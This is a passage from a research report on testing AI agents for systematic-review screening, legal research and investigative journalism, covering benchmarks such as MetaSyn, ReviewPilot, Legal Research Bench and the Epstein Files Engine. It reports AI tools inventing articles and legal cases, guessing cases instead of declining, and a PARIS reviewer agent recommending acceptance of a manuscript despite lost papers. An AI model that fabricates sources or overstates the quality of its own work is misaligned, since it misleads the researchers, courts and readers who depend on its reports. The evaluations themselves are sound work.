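The suggested default weight is 10. Weighted and ordinary MCC led to different model choices in 12 of the 22 reviews where the two could be compared.

The weighted score can still rank a screener that loses too many relevant studies above one that loses few. In the example with 2,000 records, a program that keeps only 24 of the 40 relevant records, plus 20 irrelevant ones, has a weighted MCC of 0.71, while the program that loses two studies gets 0.60. A weight of 10 counts a lost study as no worse than ten unnecessary abstracts, which might take ten minutes to read. Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent basis for the ratio. They advise review teams to set a maximum for lost evidence in advance and use the weighted score only to choose among the tools that meet it.

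Few papers report enough data to apply this advice. Of 29 papers on screening with language models, 17 reported accuracy and seven gave full counts of right and wrong decisions. Five claimed that the models saved work, but none of them accounted for the effect of missing relevant studies.

### When does a lost study change the result?

Some records wrongly excluded during abstract screening would not have reached the final review anyway. When ChatGPT-4 screened abstracts for two software reviews, it wrongly excluded 16 papers from one and 35 from the other. After full-text screening, only two of the 16 and four of the 35 still counted as lost evidence.

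For studies that do belong in a meta-analysis, the damage depends on their weight and their results. A meta-analysis is usually a weighted average, as Tu, Farina and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, and more precise studies count for more. If s is the lost study's share of the total weight, y its result and R the pooled result of the other studies, then

change caused by the loss = s × (R − y).

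Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg in the studies an agent included, but had no effect in a study it missed. Including the missed study would change the result to 4.9 mmHg if it carried 2% of the weight, which hardly matters, but to 3.0 mmHg if it carried 40%. Several small omissions can also add up if an agent tends to miss the same sort of study, such as those in other languages.

An error in extracting data can do more harm than missing a study. Tu and colleagues warn against confusing the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. In a trial with 100 patients per group, entering the standard error as the standard deviation makes the variance 100 times too small. Under the simplest method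 of pooling, the trial then gets 100 times the weight it should have.

### MetaSyn: found, then left out

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) followed each study from the search to the final report to see where agents lose studies. About 50 annotators went through 34,375 articles from Nature Portfolio journals and kept 422 reviews with a complete, readable list of included studies. The researchers matched the listed titles to the medical database PubMed and put the matches in a shared corpus of 140,585 articles, along with many similar articles the reviewers had not included.

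The researchers tested systems on 86 of the reviews. Each system received the research question, along with the population, treatment or exposure, comparison and outcome. It then had to write a report naming the studies it included. In the simplest set-up, a search program fetched the 200 best-matching articles and a model wrote the report in a single call. ProtoMA, the researchers' own system, screened every article before writing. GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, searched repeatedly.

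| System | Reference studies its searches returned | Reference studies in its report | Listed studies that were in the reference set | Screening accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% | 94.8% |
| Single call, GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% | 95.1% |
| ProtoMA, GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

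No system listed more than 51.2% of the reference studies. The screening accuracy of 95% is again misleading, because only about 17 of the 200 articles were reference studies on average, and rejecting all 200 would have scored about 91%. Across all systems, the report's overall conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) matched the published one only 51–62% of the time.

Better searching alone would not have fixed the single-call systems' omissions. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the reference studies, it still listed just 48.0% of them, and eight of its 86 reports listed none. It may have judged the others ineligible or simply not named them, and a single call doesn't show which. ProtoMA's records do show that its losses after retrieval came from screening, because it kept 49.0% of the reference studies it had retrieved and included every study it kept in its report. Search mattered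 more for GPT-Researcher. Putting the reference studies at the top of its search results raised the share that appeared in its reports from 30.3% to 48.8%.

In the single-call set-up, giving GPT-5.4 the original reviewers' eligibility criteria changed its result by only one point. But the single-call systems and ProtoMA screened studies by title and abstract, and some eligibility decisions need the full text.

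### ReviewPilot against a single prompt

In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing the work among several agents improves screening and extraction compared with a single prompt containing the eligibility criteria. One agent turns the criteria into detailed guidance, using a sample of the records. Another applies the guidance to each record, gives a reason and rates how likely the record is to qualify. Others search for papers and extract data.

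The test used 5,614 records on four infectious diseases, of which experts had included 854. ReviewPilot had the higher macro-F1 with all three models, at 0.76–0.78 compared with 0.57–0.70 for the single prompt. Xue and colleagues don't report sensitivity, but it follows from two figures they do report, the share of records kept and the average of sensitivity and specificity. These are the approximate results:

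| Model | Studies lost, single prompt | Records to check, single prompt | Studies lost, ReviewPilot | Records to check, ReviewPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 77 | 1,990 | 97 | 1,540 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42 | 2,500 | 109 | 1,460 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 | 3,000 | 77 | 1,640 |

ReviewPilot's sensitivity was 87–91%, compared with 91–97% for the single prompt. For each extra study it missed, ReviewPilot saved people from checking about 16 to 25 records. ReviewPilot is therefore the better choice if a team considers missing a study as bad as checking ten unnecessary records, but the single prompt is better if the team uses 30, as one of the papers reviewed in *LLM4SCREENLIT* did. ReviewPilot had an advantage in this test because its developers had refined it using scores on the same records. They ran each combination only once.

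ReviewPilot's benefit is clearer in data extraction. Both methods extracted five facts from each of up to 178 papers, and their F1 scores were close (0.78–0.79 for ReviewPilot and 0.76–0.77 for the single prompt). But ReviewPilot gave a fully correct value, with a quotation that a program could find in the paper, for 70–71% of the facts, compared with 53–56% for the single prompt. A person still has to check that the quotation supports the value.

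ReviewPilot's users confirm the criteria, the guidance and the list of facts to extract, and they can reverse any exclusion. In a trial review of language models in biomedicine, the system screened 3,000 records, and the researcher reinstated four that it had excluded. This left 1,705 records, but the system couldn't obtain the full text of 336, about a fifth. A review can lose more studies because their full text is unavailable than through poor screening, unless someone adds the missing papers by hand.

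### PARIS and its human checkpoints

PARIS covers more of the process, from a one-sentence question to a draft manuscript. It runs 15 specialised agents in Claude Code and stops at three points for a human to decide whether to include borderline papers, whether the collection is good enough, and whether to accept the outline. Cruz and colleagues used it for two reviews and then audited its files.

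In the review of chatbots in university education, Claude Opus 5.5 made all 72 borderline decisions because the researcher handed them back to it with instructions such as "decide yourself". In the review of automated review methods, most searches captured only the first five or six results, and the system stored one-sentence paraphrases instead of abstracts. Two accepted papers disappeared when an agent compiled the dataset. PARIS's reviewer agent still recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions.

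Cruz and colleagues have not compared PARIS with a human review, so we don't know how much evidence it loses. PARIS grades each collection out of 100, based on features such as citation links and the spread of publication years. The chatbot collection scored 81.9, an A, but a collection can score well and still lack important studies. The audit is useful mainly as a list of ways an automated review can fail unnoticed. It also shows that a checkpoint adds little protection if the person delegates the decision.

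### Reproducing published reviews

Other systems have gone through the comparison that PARIS lacks. Cruz and colleagues summarise the results of three:

- otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its medical reviews. In screening tests, it had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, while human reviewers had 81.7% and 98.1%.
- TrialMind's searches found 71–83% of the studies in 100 published reviews, compared with 14–23% for baseline searches written by people.
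- LUMEN's pooled results pointed in the same direction as published ones on 13 outcomes, at a median cost of $22.65 per review. Agreement on direction still allows large differences in the size of an effect.

General research agents have done less well. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compared several agents, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's, with a published review of myopia risk. The OpenAI and Perplexity agents found eligible studies and extracted mostly accurate descriptions, but none of the agents could do a genuine meta-analysis.

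Screening results vary widely. ProtoMA kept 49% of the retrieved reference studies, while otto-SR reached 96.7% sensitivity and the best single prompt reached 97%. ProtoMA probably scored lower partly because it had a harder task, picking out the studies in the final review from articles that already matched the question closely. Older models often did worse. In a biomedical test that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, 18 models screened three reviews each, and 46 of the 54 attempts missed more than half of the relevant papers. For extraction, F1 scores in the ReviewPilot test ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across all methods. For appraisal of bias, Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models matched experts on 84.5–89.5% of judgements about 30 trials.

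All these figures are based on the assumption that human decisions are correct, although the human reviewers compared with otto-SR missed 18% of relevant records. Suppose 100 eligible studies exist, a published review includes 80, and an agent finds 90 of them, including 72 that are in the review. Measured against the review, the other 18 count as errors and the agent's precision is 72/90, or 80%, even though every study it found is eligible.

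On average, the makers of *MetaSyn* could match only 68% of the titles listed in its test reviews to PubMed. The corpus also contains articles that appeared after the original reviewers had finished searching. When Xie and colleagues removed articles from later years, the share of reference studies in the first 20 search results rose from 34% to 44%. Some articles counted as wrong may therefore be eligible studies that were published too late for the reviewers to find. Evaluators should have a person check a disputed study against the review's protocol before counting the disagreement as the agent's mistake.

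### AI chat tools and PubMed

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from August and September 2024. Thirteen librarians asked six chat tools for articles on two medical topics and ran a simple PubMed search on each topic. A tool's consistency is the chance that a given user saw a given real article from it.

| Tool | Invented articles, share of all different articles cited | Consistency between users |
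|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 87% |
| Perplexity | 7% | 63% |
| Claude | 40% | 50% |
| Copilot | 73% | 32% |
| Gemini | 72% | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 21% |

If six users had seen completely different articles, consistency would have been 17%, so the articles ChatGPT gave its users barely overlapped. The same PubMed search gives everyone the same results on a given day.

The two PubMed searches returned 134 articles, of which 41 were relevant. Perplexity took 44 prompts to produce 42 relevant articles. Thirty-one of PubMed's relevant articles appeared in none of the chat tools' results, while Claude found 21 relevant articles that no other source returned. The librarians had kept their PubMed searches simple to imitate ordinary users, so a specialist's search would probably have found more.

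Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates of invention are out of date. The objection about consistency still matters for systematic reviews because other researchers must be able to repeat the search. The ten reports from Google's Deep Research in the section on repeated runs had few sources in common, which suggests that the problem remained in 2026.

### What should authors disclose?

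Most journals' expectations for systematic reviews start from PRISMA 2020, a checklist of 27 items to report. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, propose 16 more for reviews that use AI. Every review would have to name the system and its version, describe its tasks, state how many records the AI and people each processed, report errors, and say who checked the output and how much of it. The technical detail increases with the complexity of the system, and each level includes the requirements of those above it in the table:

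| Level | Additional details to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Ready-made software | Product, version, settings and any validation |
| 2. A model with a prompt | Model, full prompts, settings and number of repetitions |
| 3. A structured workflow | Examples given to the model, voting rules, LLM judges and later processing |
| 4. Retrieval, a fine-tuned model or a single agent | Sources, document processing, thresholds, the agent's actions and how it handled failures |
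| 5. Several agents | Roles, handoffs, resolution of conflicts and logs |

The levels describe complexity, not risk. A simple product that excludes studies with no person checking its decisions needs stronger testing than a team of agents that only drafts text for the review's authors to check in full. Zabaleta and Lin therefore ask for more validation whenever AI output can change which studies a review includes, what data it uses or what it concludes, especially if people check little of the work.

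The proposal draws on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of papers on software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers on language models. Even among 118 language-model papers whose overall assessments were all positive, 52% mentioned a standard of reliability or performance that the system had not met. PRISMA's organisers have not endorsed the checklist, and nobody has yet tested it with review teams.

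The main official guidance is a joint position statement that Cochrane issued in 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also produce reviews or set standards for them. Cruz and colleagues cite it for the principle that people must remain accountable for consequential decisions. Established practice calls for two people to screen records independently. PARIS falls short of that because one model made every decision that wasn't borderline. Xue and colleagues intend ReviewPilot to support independent human review, as Cochrane recommends.

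No one yet knows whether published reviews that used AI are better or worse than others. Jay, Morgan and colleagues plan to compare each AI-assisted review from 2023–2025 with two similar reviews that report no use of AI (*Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, 2026). They expect to finish the analysis by April 2027.

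## What have tests on legal research shown?

A single missed statute or court decision can reverse a legal answer, whereas a systematic review may hardly change if it misses one small study. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question about whether a haulage company in Virginia was allowed to stop paying rent on two refrigerated trailers. The company had picked the trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to it. The compressors then failed, and the manufacturer went bankrupt. The haulage company had to keep paying, because in Virginia a business that has accepted goods under this kind of lease must pay the finance company even if the goods are defective.

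A reliable answer has to meet five requirements:

| Requirement | In this example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The right rule for the place and date | Virginia's current rule for business leases, not its consumer rule or another state's law | Compare the rule's scope with the facts |
| An authority that exists | The cited statute or case is real | Look it up in a database |
| An authority that is still good law | No later court or legislature has overturned it | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case |
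| An authority that supports the point | It says that rent is due despite defects, not just that the lease is valid | Read it |
| Notice of contrary authority | Any decision that let a similar business stop paying | Search for the other side's best cases |

The checks for existence, validity and support follow Hicks's (2026) guide for the Free Law Project, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The nonprofit runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also say in *LLM Agents in Law* that legal searches must get the jurisdiction and date right and leave a record that a professional can inspect.

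### Legal Research Bench

Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions on US law, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric averaging 9.4 items. If the law might change, the question gives a date, and the agent must answer as of that date. Agents can search the web and CourtListener, open pages and query the documents they have saved. They have three hours per question, though 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

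An answer counts as correct only if it meets every rubric item and every web address it cites leads to the authority it names. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers meet every rubric item and 80% have valid citations. Then 80% are correct if the same answers fail both tests, 60% if no answer fails both, and 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if the two kinds of failure are independent.

Across 13 models, an average of 27.2% of answers passed. Another 4.3% met every rubric item but failed the citation check, so about one in seven of the answers that satisfied the rubric had a bad citation. These are some of the results:

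| Model | Answers that pass | Rubric points earned | Answers that pass without tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 29 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 67 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52 | $2.46 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 2.9% | 53 | $0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112 | $1.74 |

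An agent can earn 85% of the points and still fail most questions because the rubrics are long and a modest chance of missing each item adds up, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task.

Many of the omissions were serious. About 41% of failed answers missed an item that the attorneys had given the highest weight, such as the main legal conclusion. But the pass rate also depends on how many items the attorneys considered essential. It was 41.8% for questions with six items or fewer and 15.2% for those with 13 or more, though some of the questions with more items may also be harder.

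On the trailer question, three agents failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one rubric item. Kimi K2.6 met every item after 174 tool calls but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener and earned 76% of the points.

Agents did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on these than on the rest. This is the benchmark's closest measure of how agents handle contrary authority. The citation check confirms that a link leads to the named authority, but not that the authority supports the sentence citing it, which a lawyer would also check.

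### How well does the judge match attorneys?

GPT-5.4 marks the rubric items. To check its marking, three attorneys marked 341 items from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of items, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. These figures don't show that GPT-5.4 marks better than an attorney. If pairs of attorneys agree on 83.4% of yes-or-no items, each attorney agrees with the majority of the three on about 92% on average, partly because their own vote counts towards it.

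The judge passed about 17% of the items that the majority had failed, and failed about 10% of the items that the majority had passed. It agreed with the majority on 39 of the 45 whole answers. This agreement is good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors. Each model also attempted each question only once, and only two of the 12 gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were statistically significant.

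### Results in November 2026

Newer models do better. On 5 November, Vals AI's leaderboard for its own benchmark, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), ranked 91 models. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 55.8%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.3%. These scores appear to come from the 208 questions in the private test set. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon answered only one more question correctly than each of the three models in second place. Of those three, Muse Spark cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06.

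Even the top scorer failed more than four in ten questions. The best score in health law was 80%, but the best in family law was 45.5%, or 10 of 22 questions. The leaderboard has no score for lawyers, so it doesn't show how often they would meet the same standard.

### Did AI beat lawyers?

An earlier study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), did include lawyers' answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers supplied by one US firm answered 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later dropped as faulty. Those lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

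Graders gave up to three points for accuracy (a), three for citations (c) and two for presentation (f). With weights of 50, 40 and 10,

score = 50 × a/3 + 40 × c/3 + 10 × f/2.

The AI products averaged 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. Under this formula, a strength in one area can make up for a serious fault in another. An answer that states the law correctly and reads well but cites an invented case could get 50 points for accuracy, 13 for citations and 10 for presentation, or 73%. An answer that gets the law wrong but has excellent citations and presentation could get 50%, though *Legal Research Bench* would fail both answers.

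The result shows that, at least on self-contained questions, AI products could write answers that experts rated above those of practising lawyers, but it doesn't show that they could replace a lawyer's research. The questions specified where to look, for example in California's statutes, so participants didn't have to work that out as they would in practice, and nobody could ask follow-up questions. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI believes the lawyers lost marks because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer.

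The lawyers and the AI products did well on different questions. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely covered the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80–100%. On a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products 3–80%. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question, but some of the products treated it as a real estate question. The lawyers led on four of the ten types of question.

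The size of AI's advantage is also unclear. Vals AI says the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9 points. These figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the lead in the published averages is five to nine points.

The largest legal research companies were missing from Vals AI's study. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Vals AI's terms allow companies to withdraw, which can make AI look better than it is because those that expect poor results can leave. The study therefore doesn't show how the leading products compare with lawyers or ChatGPT.

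### Right answers with wrong reasons

These studies grade finished answers, but *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whole trajectories to find where legal agents go wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. An LLM judge looked for 19 kinds of legal error, such as an invented statute or a wrong deadline, and eight kinds of process error, such as misreading a search result. They call all of these errors hallucinations, a broader use of the word than usual.

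Even the best combination had at least one error in 89% of its runs. Changing the harness affected process errors much more than legal ones, as the results for GPT-5.4 show:

| Harness | Runs with a legal error | Runs with a process error |
|---|---|---|
| LawThinker, a legal harness that verifies what it retrieves | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan first | 90.5% | 66.6% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls | 90.3% | 60.1% |

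Even among correct answers to questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% had a legal error in the trajectory and 37% had a process error. For example, suppose someone in China sues after four years, when the general time limit is three. An agent that believes the limit is two years will correctly say that the claim is too late, but it would be wrong if the person had sued after two and a half years.

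Some errors tended to occur together. Agents that got a deadline wrong also chose the wrong route of appeal 2.8 times as often as would be expected if the two errors were unrelated. A reviewer who finds one of these errors should check for the other.

The error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept only the existing fixed-answer questions that six other models had failed on all 24 attempts, and a correct answer to such a question is more likely to be a lucky guess. False alarms could also inflate the rates, because the judge checks each run for so many kinds of error. The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of its decisions. If it wrongly reported each kind of legal error in 2% of runs, independently, it would find at least one error in 32% of flawless runs.

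*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a similarly selected benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, made up of case-law problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. Such tests help track progress, but they don't show how often agents fail at everyday legal work.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models can tell when a real case is cited for a claim it doesn't support. They used 85 decisions from New York's highest court to create 3,396 short claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decision supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and didn't address the rest. To create the false claims, a model reversed outcomes, attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or added precedents that the decision never mentioned.

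Seven models read the full decision and classified each claim. The table shows how often they wrongly said that the decision supported it:

| Model | Decision contradicts the claim | Decision is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average of all seven | 4.3% | 15.4% |

The average for silent decisions is 9.9% without Llama and higher with it. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to help build the dataset.

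Models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction, partly because they filled gaps with their own legal knowledge. One decision cited a section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. The claim being checked was that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone, which is what the section covers. Most models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description isn't in the decision. A lawyer might reasonably accept it too, so not every such error would mislead a court.

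A model could still be a useful first check. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, ten of them to decisions that don't address the point they are cited for. At the average rates, a model would miss one or two of the ten and wrongly flag about two of the other 90. Someone would still have to read the cases it flagged.

### Legal citations from memory

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how models cite cases without searching in *LegalCiteBench*. They gave 21 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, legal questions based on 1,000 real court opinions and asked for the cases each opinion had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. When models did badly, they nearly always named specific cases instead of declining to answer. Telling one small model not to guess made it decline 37% of the time, but didn't make it better at naming the right cases.

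The scoring is harsh because a real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. The benchmark shows the risk when an agent answers without searching or after a search finds nothing, but it doesn't test research agents, which can look cases up.

### Which databases could the agent search?

The agents in *Legal Research Bench* could use CourtListener and the open web but not a commercial citator. They still did about as well on questions about whether a rule was still valid (28.7%) as they did overall (27.2%). Open sources may therefore be enough for many such questions, though the benchmark had only 66 of them.

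In the 2025 study, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on citations. Vals AI attributes this to the products' proprietary databases, but they may also have used different models and harnesses. Vals AI removed links to proprietary sources before grading to hide each product's identity, so graders could check public sources more easily than proprietary ones. ChatGPT, which searched the web, had better citations on questions that needed the latest information. None of these studies ran the same model and harness with and without a subscription database and citator, which would be a clearer test.

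A paid product may also rely on public data. Harvey offers its customers more than nine million US court opinions from CourtListener. But in Midpage's benchmark, agents can use the company's citator and search its own collection of 14 million cases, including filings that aren't public. Scores on this benchmark partly reflect the quality of Midpage's data, so they aren't comparable with the scores of agents that search open sources.

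Public records have gaps as well. Hicks says tests of AI-written legal work mostly cover federal courts, whose filings are available in one place, although most US cases are in state courts. Missing state records might help explain the low scores in family law, which is mostly state law, but Drozdov and colleagues didn't test this.

### Fabricated cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Since then, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database that Hicks cites. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. These decisions show that professionals can miss invented cases, even though looking up a citation is one of the easiest checks.

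Court decisions about invented cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. The number of decisions can rise while AI becomes more reliable. Suppose 100,000 filings use AI in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those and issue 500 decisions. If 600,000 filings use AI the next year, the rate falls to 0.4%, and courts still notice half, they will issue 1,200.

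Evaluators need a known set of questions to measure a hallucination rate. Drozdov and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries. Those tools date from around 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

Court decisions about fabrication also reveal little about subtler mistakes. Hicks describes a test by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases cited in such a brief can all be real, so checking that they exist would not expose these mistakes.

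## What have tests on investigative work shown?

A legal benchmark can use questions with known answers, but a reporter who opens a new collection of documents may not know whether it contains a story. Researchers have tested AI on parts of investigative work, such as searching files and sorting posts, and newsrooms have counted how often reporters use it. None of the studies below measures how many discoveries an agent makes and misses over a whole investigation.

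### Why investigations resist benchmarks

Kirsten Danis, an investigations editor at the New York Times, told the Reuters Institute that "the real challenge is finding the unknowns". A benchmark, however, needs known answers. Past investigations are the obvious source, but a model may have learned those stories in training or may find them online, and repeating them has no news value. Even PolitNuggets, which leaves out facts already on Wikipedia, gives credit for finding facts that are public somewhere.

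The documents used in investigations are often confidential. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) point out in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* that leaked files can carry legal and privacy risks that rule out commercial cloud services. A newsroom can test an agent on such files and publish the scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A missed lead leaves a story untold, while a false accusation can harm an innocent person and bring a lawsuit. People make this mistake without AI too. According to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*, a congressman read out six names that the US Justice Department had blacked out in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He didn't accuse the men of specific crimes. The department then said some of them were "completely random people selected years ago for an FBI lineup".

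Results from one investigation may not apply to the next. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 studies and found that investigations tend to be one-off projects with their own methods and messy data, which makes many AI tools built for one investigation hard to reuse in another.

### The Epstein Files Engine

The best-documented case is an agent that the New York Times built to search the Epstein files. On 30 January 2026, the Justice Department released about three million pages of PDFs, some 200,000 images, 1.1 million emails and over 1,000 recordings. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent handled them.

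A reporter could type a question in plain English, or just a name. A language model turned it into queries in SQL, a standard language for searching databases. For a question about what the files contained on a person and what was new, the Engine worked in four steps:

1. It searched the files for pages with the person's name or a variant of it, leaving out pages already flagged as duplicates.
2. It searched the Times's archive for articles that mentioned the person.
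3. It searched a feed of other news organisations' headlines about Epstein.
4. The model combined the results into a report with citations and a section on existing coverage.

The comparison with earlier coverage made the Engine more than a search tool, since a reporter new to the subject wouldn't know which details were old. But the comparison was only a rough guide to novelty. In the published example, the query for outside coverage searched only headlines, so a fact in the body of another newspaper's article could still look new.

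### Separating new pages from known ones

The files contained many copies of the same page, some from earlier releases and some with a different scan quality or reference number. The Times compared pages by their text and by their appearance. For a page with both,

similarity = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) / 3.

The constant 1 prevents blank pages from breaking the calculation. The program flagged a pair as duplicates if the result was at least 0.92. Two pages with identical text (a text similarity of 1) and an image similarity of 0.76 would just reach the threshold, because (1 + 0.76 + 1)/3 = 0.92.

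After the main reporting was over, Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on 400 pairs of pages that one person had labelled. They estimated how it would have performed at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged pairs that were duplicates (precision) | Duplicates that were flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92, used by the Times | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

The Times chose a threshold that removed most repeated material and flagged about 630,000 of 2.7 million pages. At 28% precision, roughly 450,000 of the flagged pages, or a sixth of the collection, were not duplicates. Any query that excluded flagged pages, as the published example did, could have hidden new material.

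Some of the false matches were especially valuable, such as copies of the same page with different parts blacked out, where one copy can reveal a name that the other hides. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using such matches to find stories. Moving flagged pages down the results instead of removing them would keep these matches available.

The recall figure has limits too. The researchers compared each page only with its closest match, so they didn't measure whether the method found every copy. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 69% to 100%.

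### What do 20 published stories prove?

The Engine opened to reporters on 9 February. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. Some of these questions led to about 60 targeted reports, and at least 20 of those contributed to published articles on subjects such as politics, finance and sport.

These figures show that reporters found the Engine worth using and that some of its output led to work that passed the Times's editorial checks. They don't give an error rate, because many of the 4,500 questions were probably not attempts to find a story, and a correct finding may go unpublished because it isn't interesting. Nguyen and colleagues say that most leads about living people and unproven allegations failed verification, but they don't say how many were false and how many merely lacked proof.

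The figures also don't show how many stories the Times would have found anyway. The Times assigned a large team to the files, and reporters had prepared lists of names and questions before the release. According to the Reuters Institute, one major BBC story from the same files began with a listener who had searched them herself.

A comparison group would help answer this question. Editors could randomly assign 40 names from the files, 20 to reporters with the Engine and 20 to reporters with ordinary search tools, and allow the same time for each. If the first group confirmed six new leads and the second confirmed five, the Engine would account for about one of the six. With numbers this small, that difference could also be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work for the Times, acknowledge that they ran no controlled study. They also didn't test whether the archive and outside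 headlines improved the leads.

The Times told reporters not to trust the Engine's statistical claims and to check every finding against the cited documents. It applies a similar rule to its other AI tools, and says in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, that reporters learn to treat AI output as "leads, not facts". The accuracy of the published stories therefore reflects both the Engine and the reporters who used it.

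### Searching confidential files on a laptop

Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert tested whether newsrooms could keep sensitive documents on their own machines. They ran three small models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. One task was to prepare a briefing from 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment. The other was to find possible stories in 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course near Aberdeen.

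The system summarised the collection, planned several lines of research, searched for each one separately, wrote a report on each and merged the reports that passed an automatic check. A full run typically took two to three hours. The researchers then checked every claim in the separate reports. They gave each hallucination a weight of 1 (minor), 2 (major) or 3 (critical) and averaged the totals:

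severity index = (minor + 2 × major + 3 × critical) / number of reports.

| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Severity index | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

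(Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course documents.)

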